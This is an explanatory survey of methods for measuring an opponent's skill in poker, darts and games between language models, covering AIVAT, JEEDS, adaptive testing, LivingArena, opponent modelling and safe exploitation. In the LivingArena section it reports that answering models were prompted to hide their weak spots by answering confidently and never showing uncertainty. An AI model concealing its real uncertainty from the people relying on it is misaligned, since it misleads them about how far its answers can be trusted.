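In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals, who each spent dozens of hours on the match. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In simulations of the same game, two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 130 big blinds per 100 hands. If Claudico's match was similar, the standard error after 80,000 hands was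 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so the loss was about two standard errors from zero.

### Taking the luck out of poker results

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", estimates how much of a result came from luck and subtracts it. It needs a rough estimate of what a hand is worth at each point. Whenever chance or the agent's own randomised strategy picks among several possibilities, AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened. In simplified form:

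$$\text{corrected result} = v + \sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{a} p_j(a)\,u_j(a) \;-\; u_j(a_j)\Big)$$

Here $v$ is the number of chips won or lost, and $j$ runs over the deals of cards and the agent's own choices. $p_j(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$, $u_j(a)$ is the estimated value of the hand after it, and $a_j$ is the outcome that occurred. Suppose the agent is dealt a pair of aces, with an estimated value of 8 big blinds, and the average deal is worth 0. The correction is −8. Later the agent's strategy chooses with equal probability between a raise worth 3 more and a call worth 1 more, and it raises. The average is 2, so the correction is −1. If the agent wins 10 big blinds, its corrected result is 10 − 8 − 1 = 1.

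Each correction averages out to zero because the agent knows the probability of every card and of each of its own actions. Poor value estimates therefore remove less of the luck, but the long-run average stays correct. Burch and colleagues prove this, which also means that a player can't improve its measured score by adapting its play to the method.

AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the agent could have held while betting as it did, weighted by how likely each holding was. This works because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the agent held.

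Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em in which a program played a copy of itself. With a big blind of 2 chips, AIVAT cut the standard deviation per hand by 68 percent, from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The reduction was the same when the opponent was a much stronger program. The number of hands needed to detect an edge is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT cuts it by a factor of about ten. In the self-play game, detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 259,000 hands from raw results and about 25,000 with AIVAT. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the same technique removed even more of the luck from the results of DeepStack, a later poker program.

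How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on how well its value estimates fit the opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game, the reduction was 99.8 percent when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, and 75 percent against an opponent that called or raised at random. An agent facing an unknown opponent is closer to the second case.

To use AIVAT in full, the agent must know the probabilities of its own moves, and a language model that improvises its bets may not. It could still correct for the luck of the cards, but that correction alone reduced the standard deviation by just 18 percent, which cuts the number of hands needed by about a third. In Burch and colleagues' tests, AIVAT also used the opponent's private cards. A match organiser can record these, but a player usually doesn't see the cards that an opponent folds.

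In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed that value estimates chosen after seeing the hands can give false measures of skill. They used 10,000 hands that Pluribus, a poker program, had played against professionals. Pluribus lost money overall, but AIVAT showed that it was the better player. When Kim and Sandholm chose the value estimates after seeing the hands, one set made every player a winner by more than 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other sets made Pluribus a highly significant winner or a highly significant loser from the same hands. An agent therefore has to fix its value estimates before it looks at the results of its probes. Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates cuts the number of hands needed by up to 43 percent, though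 it can bias the result.

### Estimating skill from moves

Even 25,000 hands is a lot for a probe. A game's result is a single number, while its moves show what the player did in each situation.

*Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) distinguishes *decision-making skill*, how well a player chooses what to attempt, from *execution skill*, how precisely the player carries it out. In darts, an observer knows where the dart landed but not where the player aimed, so a dart in a poor area may come from a good choice of target and an unsteady hand, or from a bad choice and a steady hand.

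Their method, JEEDS, estimates both at once. It starts from a list of possible throwers, each with two numbers. The first, $\sigma$, is the typical size of the throwing error, and the second, $\lambda$, measures how reliably the thrower picks good targets. On a full dartboard, the method uses 33 values of each, or 1,089 possible throwers, all equally likely at first. It processes each throw as follows:

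1. For each $\sigma$, calculate the expected score $V(t,\sigma)$ of aiming at each point $t$, allowing for the places where the dart might land.
2. For each $\lambda$, calculate how likely the thrower is to aim at each point. Better targets are more likely, by the formula $P(t \mid \sigma,\lambda) = e^{\lambda V(t,\sigma)} / \sum_{t'} e^{\lambda V(t',\sigma)}$.
3. Multiply the probability of each target by the probability that a dart aimed there would land where this one did, and add up over all targets. This gives the probability of the throw for that thrower.
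4. Update the probabilities of all 1,089 throwers by Bayes' rule.

If two targets are worth 2 points and 1 point on average, a thrower with $\lambda = 0$ chooses between them at random. One with $\lambda = 1$ picks the better target 73 percent of the time, and one with $\lambda = 3$ picks it 95 percent of the time. The calculation is the same as for the weak or strong stranger, but with 1,089 types instead of two. Darts clustered tightly around a poor target suggest a precise thrower who makes bad decisions.

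Archibald and Nieves-Rivera compared JEEDS with two simpler methods that estimate only execution skill. One uses only results. It finds the throwing error that would produce the observed average score if the player always aimed perfectly. The other uses moves and assumes that the player nearly always aims at one of a few good targets. In a simplified, one-dimensional version of darts where players made perfect decisions, the move-based method needed about a tenth as many throws as the results-based method, but the results-based method was slightly more accurate after 1,000 throws.

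Most counterparts aren't perfect decision-makers. The simulated throwers had typical errors between 3 and 150 millimetres, and they threw at a full dartboard whose scores were reshuffled before every throw. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, in millimetres, in estimating a thrower's typical error after 1,000 throws.

| Thrower | Results only | Moves, assuming good aim | JEEDS |
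|---|---|---|---|
| Always aims at the best target | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Favours better targets, to varying degrees | 26 | 31 | 6 |
| Sometimes aims at random | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| Aims far from the best target on purpose | 26 | 48 | 15 |

The simple methods treat every bad decision as a bad throw, so they are accurate only for the first kind of thrower. JEEDS also worked on throwers who chose targets in a way its formula doesn't describe. JEEDS did worst on the last kind, which tried to hide its precision by aiming as far from the best target as it could while still earning a set share of the best score.

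Decision-making skill was much harder to estimate. On a scale where 0 percent means aiming at random and 100 percent means always choosing the best target, JEEDS was typically off by 30 points or more for throwers who favoured better targets to varying degrees, but by only about 5 for those who chose perfectly. Once the throwing error passed roughly 100 millimetres, the estimates were close to useless, because an unsteady player scores about the same whatever the target, and the data therefore contain little evidence of bad choices. This should be less of a problem in card games or negotiations between programs, where each move is carried out exactly as chosen. But JEEDS also needs the value of every possible action, which a poker program can estimate but nobody can calculate for a sentence in a negotiation.

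Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also tried the methods on Major League Baseball pitchers. They chose the ten pitchers who gave up the fewest walks per inning in the 2021 season and the ten who gave up the most. A walk usually means a pitcher has missed the strike zone repeatedly, so the rate is a rough measure of accuracy. They used up to 1,000 fastballs of each type per pitcher and a model of how good each location was against each batter.

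JEEDS rated all ten low-walk pitchers as more accurate than all ten high-walk ones, without using walk data. The results-based method did the same, but the move-based one put two pitchers from each group on the wrong side. The estimated spread ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 feet. This was an easy test because it compared only the extremes, and the pitchers' true accuracy is unknown. JEEDS also put every pitcher's decision-making between 86 and 98.5 percent, and the five highest scores all went to high-walk pitchers. Without an independent measure of where pitchers meant to throw, it's hard to tell whether those pitchers choose better or whether JEEDS overestimates their decision-making when it accounts for their wilder throws.

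JEEDS assumes that skill stays constant, but a person tires and an AI service may switch models partway through a negotiation. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) drops that assumption. Its method keeps a large set of guesses, each a complete description of the player's skill. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. It periodically redraws the set in proportion to those weights, and it shifts the guesses slightly so that they can follow changes in skill.

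### Training a language model to form beliefs about its opponent

JEEDS needs a formula for how skill turns into moves. Another approach is to train a language model to form its own beliefs from an opponent's moves. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes how to do this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Before each move, the model writes down a guess about the opponent's private information and chooses a move based on that guess. It trains by playing against itself, alternating between improving the guesses and improving the moves. A guess earns a higher reward if it makes the opponent's next action more probable, as judged by the model itself, so training never requires revealing the opponent's actual private information.

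The test games were price bargaining and a five-round version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. Each player had a hidden persona that set its style of negotiating or betting. The fully trained model averaged a reward of 0.32 in bargaining, compared with 0.20 for a version that made the same kind of guesses but was trained only on its moves. In poker, the averages were 0.09 and 0.03.

In a further test, the experimenters replaced the trained model's guesses about persona with either random personas or the true ones. In one bargaining role, the model earned 0.01 with a random persona, 0.16 with its own guess and 0.20 with the true persona. Its guesses therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing the truth.

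These beliefs were about style, not skill. The same reward might work for skill, since "this player overestimates weak hands" also predicts what the player will do next, but no experiment tested this. All the opponents also ran on the same base model as the agent. A model that predicts others from what it would do itself may be less accurate about an opponent built on a different base model.

### Choosing the most informative question

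Many situations that arise in games are uninformative because almost any player would handle them the same way. With a test question, the agent chooses the situation. *Adaptive testing* does this for exams. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as picking each question from a pool with known difficulties, based on how informative the question would be given the current estimate of the person's ability.

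The standard theory starts from a simple model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the person's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}, \qquad I = P(1-P)$$

The second quantity, $I$, is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one answer adds to the precision of the ability estimate. It equals the square of the slope of the first curve divided by the variance of the answer. It is largest, at 0.25, when $P$ is one half, because a small difference in ability changes the chance of success the most there. The most informative question is therefore one that the person has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that the person would get right 90 percent of the time gives only 0.09. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so 20 even-chance questions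 give about the same precision as 56 of the easier ones. If the person can guess, as in a multiple-choice test, the best question is somewhat easier, because lucky guesses make the results of hard questions less informative.

The rule is for measuring ability, but the agent usually has to make a decision. For the stranger who is either weak or strong, the even-chance problem is harder than the one in the example. Under the same model, weak players would miss it 71 percent of the time and strong players 29 percent. It gives slightly more information about the stranger's type (0.13 bits instead of 0.12) but is worth slightly less money before costs ($1.52 instead of $1.60), because more strong players would miss it, and playing a strong player by mistake costs more than turning a weak one away.

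### Language models that test each other

An agent that meets a stranger rarely has a pool of questions with known difficulties, so it may have to write its own. LivingArena measured how well language models do this. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek questioned each other in all 45 pairings. Each pair played four games of 20 rounds, and each model asked the questions in ten rounds and answered in the other ten, for 3,600 rounds in total.

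In each round, the questioner used the record of earlier rounds to write a new question in one of six fields, such as logic, code or natural science. It also had to supply the answer and a way to check it. Three other models served as judges. The question went to the answerer only if all three accepted it as clear and correct, and the judges then graded the answer by majority vote.

The answerer gained a point for a correct answer, and the questioner gained a point for a wrong one. The questioner lost a point if its question was rejected. From the third wrong answer in the same field, the questioner's reward shrank, which encouraged it to look for other weaknesses, but in the last two rounds it always received the full reward.

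Chen and colleagues found that a model that had failed in a field was more likely to fail there again. They used the first two games of each pairing to find fields where the answerer had failed, then looked at new questions in the last two games. When the same model asked the new questions, the answerer failed 31.4 percent of the time in those fields and 7.1 percent of the time in fields with no earlier failure. When a different model asked them, the figures were 18.3 and 3.6 percent. Part of this gap may come from weaker models, which fail in many fields and so account for more of the earlier failures. Still, the gap appeared even when the questioner changed, which shows that the failures weren't just a quirk of one model's questions. An agent that finds one error should probably ask a second question in the same field.

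The questioners only sometimes followed a wrong answer with another question in the same field. They did so 20.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent after a correct answer. In a comparison of prompts, reducing the strategic advice raised the rate after a wrong answer from 24.7 to 35.6 percent, probably because the full prompt pushed the models to search widely.

Answering and questioning were partly separate skills, with a correlation of 0.76 between the rankings in the two roles. GPT-5.5 came first in both, with 98.6 percent of its answers correct and 23.1 percent of its questions exposing an error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was second in answer accuracy, but only 5.3 percent of its questions exposed an error. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3 percent correctly but came last as a questioner, because the judges rejected 30 percent of its questions. Some rejected questions had calculations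 that contradicted the stated answer, and some code questions depended on an unspecified software version. In other cases, the model identified a flaw while checking its work but left the question unchanged.

This matters for an agent that writes its own probes, because it has no panel of judges. Rejection rates ranged from 8 to 30 percent and averaged about 16. If an agent's answer key were wrong at the average rate, a flawless counterpart would appear to miss about one question in six, and the agent could mistake a strong player for a weaker one.

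Few of the questions had close to an even chance of being answered correctly. Six of the ten answerers got more than 90 percent right, even though the questioners were trying to find something they couldn't do. When Chen and colleagues restricted a whole tournament to the humanities and social sciences, models answered 98.3 percent of the questions correctly, so that field revealed almost nothing about their skill. Quantitative questions were the most revealing, with 83.8 percent answered correctly. Logic questions were nearly as revealing, but the judges rejected 39.6 percent of them.

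The prompt also told answerers to hide their weak spots by giving their best guess confidently and never showing uncertainty, because the questioner would use any hesitation to target them. This hides the counterpart's own doubt, which is a useful signal, but someone who can check the answers can still catch the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues didn't vary this instruction, so its effect on the results is unknown. The answerers had no reason to fail on purpose, since they earned points for correct answers. The judges were also language models, so they may share some of the contestants' mistakes, and no human expert audited their decisions.

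### Whether skill carries over between games

A counterpart that answers logic questions well may still be a poor negotiator. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in five games. Two were the stag hunt and chicken; in chicken, both players do worst if neither backs down. In Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and their combined output sets the price. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a budget among several battlefields. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

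Every model played every other in 300 single-round runs per game. The table shows average scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100 within each game.

| Model | Chicken | Blotto | Cournot | Stag hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 (3 billion) | 87.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 (8 billion) | 69.6 | 50.5 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 83.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |
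| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 69.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |

The largest model, Llama 3.3, came first in Cournot duopoly but second to last in chicken. The smallest Granite model had the best score in both chicken and the auction, where it always bid the true value. Across all ten models, the rankings in chicken and Cournot duopoly had a correlation of about −0.2, so a model's rank in one game was a poor predictor of its rank in the other. Size correlated only weakly with score overall (0.37). The correlation was strongest in Cournot duopoly (0.66) and nearly absent in the stag hunt (0.12).

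Some of this unevenness reflects temperament rather than skill. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model did not back down in 96 percent of its games of chicken, while the 3- and 30-billion versions always did. A model's score therefore depends on its opponents, since one that never backs down does well against cautious models and badly against others like itself. These were fairly small models playing single rounds without conversation, and a larger gap in general ability may carry over better. In Project Deal, for instance, Claude Opus got better prices than Claude Haiku, although Anthropic hadn't chosen either for its bargaining ability.

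The number of runs needed also depended on the game. Mammadli and colleagues found that the number of model pairs they could reliably tell apart levelled off at about 150 runs per matchup. In some games, even all 300 runs could not reliably separate the models. In Cournot duopoly, 20 runs were enough to put 95 percent of pairs in the same order as the full sample, while Colonel Blotto took 200. Nearly all the models split their Blotto budget evenly and scored about 50, so a probe in that game would have been wasted.

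General reputation is also a loose guide. The LivingArena ranking correlated at only 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between answers, and at 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, a fixed test of knowledge. An agent that knows which model it is facing can use such scores as a starting estimate, but it will learn more from a small version of the interaction it is about to enter.

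## Probing a poker opponent at a limited cost

A bet in poker is often also a probe, because the opponent's response reveals something about how it plays. In a two-player hand, the players hold private cards and take turns to fold (give up the pot), call (match the other's bet) or raise (increase it). If nobody folds, both players show their cards at the end, in the *showdown*. The agent knows the deck, the rules and the payoffs, so it can calculate the most it could lose on average by making a probing bet. A *safe probe* keeps this loss within a limit set in advance.

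In poker, the agent can also look for specific mistakes instead of waiting for results. It may need tens of thousands of hands to judge from results who is better, even after AIVAT has removed much of the luck, but it can notice sooner that an opponent folds far too often.

### Building a model of the opponent

An early approach was to count an opponent's actions. Loki, a program that Darse Billings and colleagues at the University of Alberta described in 1998, kept a table for each opponent with a weight for every pair of cards the opponent might hold. It also counted how often that opponent folded, called and raised in different situations, and used the counts to adjust the weights after each action. A raise was much stronger evidence of a very good hand if it came from an opponent who raised only a tenth of the time than from one who raised half the time.

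Southey, Bowling and colleagues took a Bayesian approach in *Bayes' Bluff* (2005). Their agent treats the opponent's whole strategy as the unknown, as the earlier example did with "weak or strong". There are far too many strategies to track, so the agent draws a small number at random before the match and updates only their probabilities. It can then play the best response to their probability-weighted average, to the most probable one, or to one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

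In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) started from an approximate equilibrium strategy and looked for the opponent's deviations from it. Suppose the equilibrium raises 50 percent of the time when first to act, and the opponent has raised in 30 of 100 such chances. Their program gives the equilibrium the weight of five imaginary observations, so its estimate is (2.5 + 30) / 105, or 31 percent. If the opponent had only one chance and did not raise, the estimate would be 2.5 / 6, or 42 percent.

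The program then guesses which hands the opponent raises with. It starts from the equilibrium strategy and removes the weakest raising hands until the raising frequency matches the estimate, so the modeled opponent plays fairly sensibly but raises too little. Finally, the program plays the best response to that model.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the program in two-player limit Texas hold'em, in 3,000-hand matches that the players repeated with the seats swapped. The program played the equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands and updated its model every 50 hands after that. Against Dr. Sahbak, a weak entrant in a 2008 computer poker competition, it won 1.16 small bets a hand, compared with 0.67 for a program that played an approximate equilibrium throughout. Against GUS2, another weak entrant, the figures were 0.81 and 0.64.

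Equilibrium play left gaps in what the agent learned about its opponent. Against a program that always raised, the agent's win rate fell for several hundred hands after it switched to exploitation. In hand 1,006, it reached the last betting round with only a ten high. It had rarely made a long series of raises on that round, so it had almost no evidence of how this opponent would respond. It therefore assumed the opponent would follow the equilibrium and fold weak hands to a raise, and it kept raising. The opponent raised back with any hand, and the agent lost a large pot.

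In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) showed that the sampling approach has a flaw that more data doesn't cure. A modelling method is *consistent* if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows, provided that the strategy stays the same. Suppose an agent at rock-paper-scissors has sampled three strategies:

| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
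|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The opponent in fact throws at random, which is the exact average of the three strategies. Even so, after 300 rounds with 100 of each throw, Bayes' rule makes the first strategy more than 600 times as probable as its nearest rival, and the gap keeps growing. The agent then always throws scissors, expecting to win 20 cents a round. It actually breaks even, and a better-informed opponent could take a dollar a round from it.

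Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one given the observations. When a fold hides the opponent's cards, the method adds up the probabilities of all the hands the opponent could have held. It represents a strategy as the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, which makes every local maximum a global maximum, so a standard optimiser can find the best answer.

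He tested this in Kuhn poker, which has three cards (a king, a queen and a jack), a one-dollar ante from each player and a single possible bet of one dollar. The methods played 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents. By the end, the new method was earning 57.3 cents a hand, compared with 55.7 for the best sampling method and 57.6 for an agent that knew the opponent's strategy. Playing the equilibrium strategy best suited to each opponent earned 17.3 cents. The flaw in sampling therefore reduced earnings only slightly here, although ten samples cover a three-card game much better than they would cover Texas hold'em.

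Consistency also requires the agent to keep using, in some minimum share of hands, a set of strategies whose results together determine the opponent's strategy. Ganzfried points out that playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee this, since that response may avoid the situations in which the model is wrong.

### What a fold hides

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the agent bets every time. The opponent either folds, which hides its cards, or calls, which leads straight to a showdown. Over many hands, the agent sees the opponent call with a strong hand in 40 percent of all hands, call with a weak one in 10 percent, and fold in the other 50 percent.

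An agent that looks only at the cards it has seen would conclude that the opponent never folds a strong hand, because every strong hand at showdown had called. But it knows that half of all hands are strong. If 40 percent of hands are strong hands that called, the missing 10 percent must be strong hands that folded:

$$\text{fold rate with a strong hand} = \frac{0.5 - 0.4}{0.5} = 20\%$$

The same subtraction gives a fold rate of 80 percent with weak hands. The margin of error on the 20 percent estimate is about 19 percentage points after 100 hands and about 2 after 10,000.

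Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the general form of the error. If $p(a)$ is the true probability that the opponent takes action $a$ with a particular hand, an estimate based only on showdowns approaches

$$\frac{P(\text{showdown} \mid a)}{P(\text{showdown})}\; p(a)$$

where both showdown probabilities are for that same hand. In the example, a strong hand calls 80 percent of the time, a call always leads to showdown, and 80 percent of strong hands reach showdown. The estimate of the call rate is therefore (1 / 0.8) × 0.8, or 100 percent. More hands only make the agent surer of the wrong number. In Guo's simulations with 100,000 hands, estimates based on showdowns alone contradicted the publicly visible fold and call counts in all 40 cases.

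The missing cards can change the right decision. A second opponent might also fold half the time, but fold 80 percent of its strong hands and only 20 percent of its weak ones. Guo calls such a pair *public twins* because their visible actions are identical. Suppose each player has put in a dollar, and the agent holds a middling hand that beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. If the agent checks (declines to bet), it breaks even against both opponents. If it bets a dollar, on average it loses 10 cents against the first and wins $1.10 against the second.

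The agent can tell the twins apart only by the cards shown after a call. In full poker, a call often leads to more betting, and the cards stay hidden if either side later folds. The agent can at least avoid folding by checking and calling until the showdown. This probe costs money whenever the agent calls a bet and the opponent has the better hand.

### Exploring in a short match

Whether such probes pay off depends on how many hands remain. In a 200-hand match, 50 hands of probing at 10 cents each cost 5 dollars, so using the information has to add more than 3.3 cents a hand to the player's winnings over the other 150. In a 10,000-hand match, a gain of about 0.05 cents a hand would cover the same cost.

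People rarely play one opponent for more than a few hundred hands, so in 2005 Hoehn and colleagues studied short matches, using Kuhn poker. Even in this tiny game, they found it impractical to learn the most profitable counter-strategy in so few hands. With a rough model of the opponent, their agents could still do better than the equilibrium strategy fairly quickly.

They also found that some equilibrium strategies are better probes than others, although all of them guarantee the same result. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses at worst an average of an eighteenth of a dollar a hand, whichever equilibrium strategy it uses. At one extreme, it never makes the first bet, so it never learns how the opponent responds to one. At the other, it bets with every king and a third of its jacks, so it sees the opponent's response to a bet in 44 percent of hands.

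### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm claimed that no agent could exploit an opponent without giving up its guarantee of the game value. Suppose an agent has won $50 in the first half of a 100-round match and decides to risk at most a dollar a round in the second half by deviating from the equilibrium. If the opponent was playing the equilibrium and the $50 came from luck alone, deviating could lose the agent money on average over the whole match, even though it risks only its winnings.

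Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their own claim in a 2015 paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, as Jeary and Turrini recount. The agent can exploit an opponent safely if it counts what the opponent's mistakes have given away on average and ignores what the agent happened to win. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes *gifts*, meaning play that would do worse than the game value against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies.

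Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw breaks even against a player who chooses at random. An agent can profit from an opponent who throws paper 60 percent of the time only if it stops playing at random. If the rules added a late throw that always loses, each late throw by the opponent would give the agent exactly a dollar, whatever the agent did.

The agent keeps an account that starts at zero, and it never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds the balance. After one late throw, the balance is a dollar. The agent might then throw at random half the time and scissors the other half, which risks an average loss of 50 cents. It updates the balance by the strategy's average result against the opponent's throw, not by the money that changed hands in the round. If the opponent throws paper, the balance rises to $1.50, and if the opponent throws rock, it drops to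 50 cents. Since the balance never goes below zero, the agent's expected total never falls below the game value.

Jeary and Turrini extended the idea to agents that have only an approximate equilibrium. Their account measures gifts relative to the worst-case result of the agent's starting strategy. If that strategy could lose 2 cents a hand, the agent can exploit opponents while guaranteeing an average loss of at most 2 cents a hand. One of their algorithms plays the starting strategy until the account can cover a full best response to the opponent model. It assumes that the agent sees the opponent's cards after every hand, which again fails when a hand ends in a fold.

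This strict guarantee makes the agent miss some profit, because it can't exploit an opponent that plays paper too often but never throws late. To profit from such an opponent, the agent has to risk some loss, and it then needs a way to gain as much as possible for the loss it risks.

### Restricted Nash responses

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the standard method, the *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can, knowing that the agent is trying to exploit the model. The agent then finds the equilibrium of this modified game. The result ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy when $p$ is 0 to a full best response to the model when $p$ is 1.

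For the paper-heavy opponent, the solution takes one of three forms, depending on $p$. If $p$ is below about 56 percent, the agent plays at random. If it is between 56 and 89 percent, the agent throws paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. Above 89 percent, it always throws scissors. The table compares these strategies with the half-and-half mixture from the first section, in cents per round.

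| Agent's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Half random, half always scissors | 17.5 | 50 |
| One third paper, two thirds scissors | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Always scissors | 35 | 100 |

The restricted response earns more than the simple mixture and risks less. The mixture still throws rock a sixth of the time, even though rock does badly against a paper-heavy opponent, and it throws too little paper to protect itself against rock. Michael Johanson and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2007, showed that restricted responses give the best available trade-offs between gain and exploitability. A later variant, the data biased response, sets $p$ separately for each decision, so the agent can rely more on the model where it has more data.

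### Safe Active De-censoring: paying for a look at the cards

Restricted responses limit how much the agent can lose by acting on a model of its opponent, but the agent also has to limit its losses while building the model. Guo's method, Safe Active De-censoring, applies the same kind of limit to both probing and exploitation. The agent starts with a near-equilibrium strategy, its *blueprint*, which guarantees $v_{\text{ref}}$ a hand. It chooses a permitted loss $\rho$ and uses only strategies that guarantee at least $v_{\text{ref}} - \rho$ against any opponent.

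The central quantity is the *safe observation capacity* of a situation $I$, such as an opponent facing a bet on the last round with a weak hand:

$$\kappa_\rho(I) = \max_{x \in S(\rho)} \omega_x(I)$$

Here $S(\rho)$ is the set of strategies that respect the limit, and $\omega_x(I)$ is how often strategy $x$ would bring about situation $I$, counting only the cards and the agent's own choices. The capacity is therefore the highest such frequency the agent can reach without breaking its limit.

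Suppose the capacity is 10 percent, and the opponent's play reaches the situation and then a showdown 40 percent of the time. The agent then sees a relevant hand in at most 4 percent of hands, so if it needs 400 relevant hands, it has to play about 10,000 in total. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the capacity and to the square of the error that the agent will tolerate. Guo proves that, under certain conditions, no safe method can do much better than this.

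A larger permitted loss $\rho$ raises the capacity, but with diminishing returns. If the blueprint never reaches a situation, the capacity is zero when no loss is permitted and at first grows in proportion to $\rho$, so halving a small permitted loss doubles the number of hands needed to learn the same thing. The agent can use this relationship to work out how much risk it must take to gain a given amount of information, which it also needed to know for the value-of-information calculation in the practice-problem example.

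The method works in batches. For the first fifth of the hands, the agent plays the blueprint and compares the opponent's visible actions with those of an equilibrium player, ignoring differences that chance could explain. For the remaining hands, it plays a mixture of safe probes aimed at the situations that look unusual, going to showdown where it can. It recovers the fold rates by the subtraction described above. It then finds the safe strategy with the best worst-case result against opponents still consistent with the evidence. That worst-case result, measured from $v_{\text{ref}}$, is the *certified gain*.

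Guo tested this on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em game, with an ante of one chip, a permitted loss of half a chip a hand and a million hands per match. The table gives certified gains in chips a hand. "Blueprint only" means the agent played the blueprint for all million hands and used only visible actions. "Random probes" means it chose which situations to look at without regard to the evidence.

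| Opponent | Blueprint only | Random probes | Safe Active De-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Folds too much on the last round | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.692 |
| Folds too much on the round before | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Calls badly, with cards often visible | 0.232 | 0.294 | 0.297 |

Against the opponent that folded too much on the last round, the agent's true average gain rose from 0.688 to 0.810 with probing, close to the 0.828 available to a safe agent that knew the opponent's strategy. The agent was already exploiting this opponent quite well from visible actions, so much of the benefit of probing was that the agent could prove more of its gain. Targeting the probes mattered less for true gains than for certified ones, and against the other two flawed opponents, random probes produced slightly higher true gains than targeted ones. However, an agent deciding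 whether to play would do better to compare the fee with the certified gain.

A permitted loss of half a chip per hand is large when the ante is one chip. With a limit of 0.1 chips, the certified gain against the first flawed opponent was 0.271, compared with 0.174 without probes.

Public twins are a harder test, because nothing in the opponent's visible actions would prompt the agent to investigate. Guo reserves some hands for a fixed set of probes that covers every situation on a list drawn up in advance. With visible actions alone, the agent could certify nothing beyond the blueprint's guarantee of −0.065 chips a hand, however many hands it played. With the reserved probes and a million hands, it detected the twin in all 30 runs and certified a result of 0.655, out of a possible 0.815. It raised no false alarms in 30 runs against the ordinary opponent. Detection alone took far less data,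 and in a separate test 3,000 hands were enough to identify the twin in all 100 runs.

### CS-RNR: acting only on confirmed deviations

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) addresses the next decision, when to act on what the agent has seen. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is reliable if the agent checks it once. But if the agent checks after every hand and acts the first time the interval excludes equilibrium play, it will eventually mistake luck for a weakness in its opponent.

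A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each new observation, wide enough that all of them contain the true value at once with 95 percent probability. The agent can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. The method works for average winnings as well as for action frequencies, but its intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Li and Huang's formula, which also accounts for tracking 30 frequencies at once, gives a margin of about 23 percentage points either way after 100 observations and about 7 after 1,000. An ordinary interval centered on one half has a margin of about 10 points after 100 observations.

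Their method, CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy. It sorts the opponent's decisions into groups, for example by betting round and by whether the opponent faces a raise, and counts the actions in each group.
2. At set points in the match, it compares each frequency with the equilibrium. A deviation counts as confirmed only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
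3. For each confirmed deviation, the opponent model uses the end of the interval nearest the equilibrium. If the equilibrium folds 20 percent of the time and the opponent has folded 60 times in 100, the interval is roughly 37 to 83 percent, and the model assumes 37.
4. The agent calculates a restricted response to this model for a value of $p$ from a short list between 0 and 0.9.
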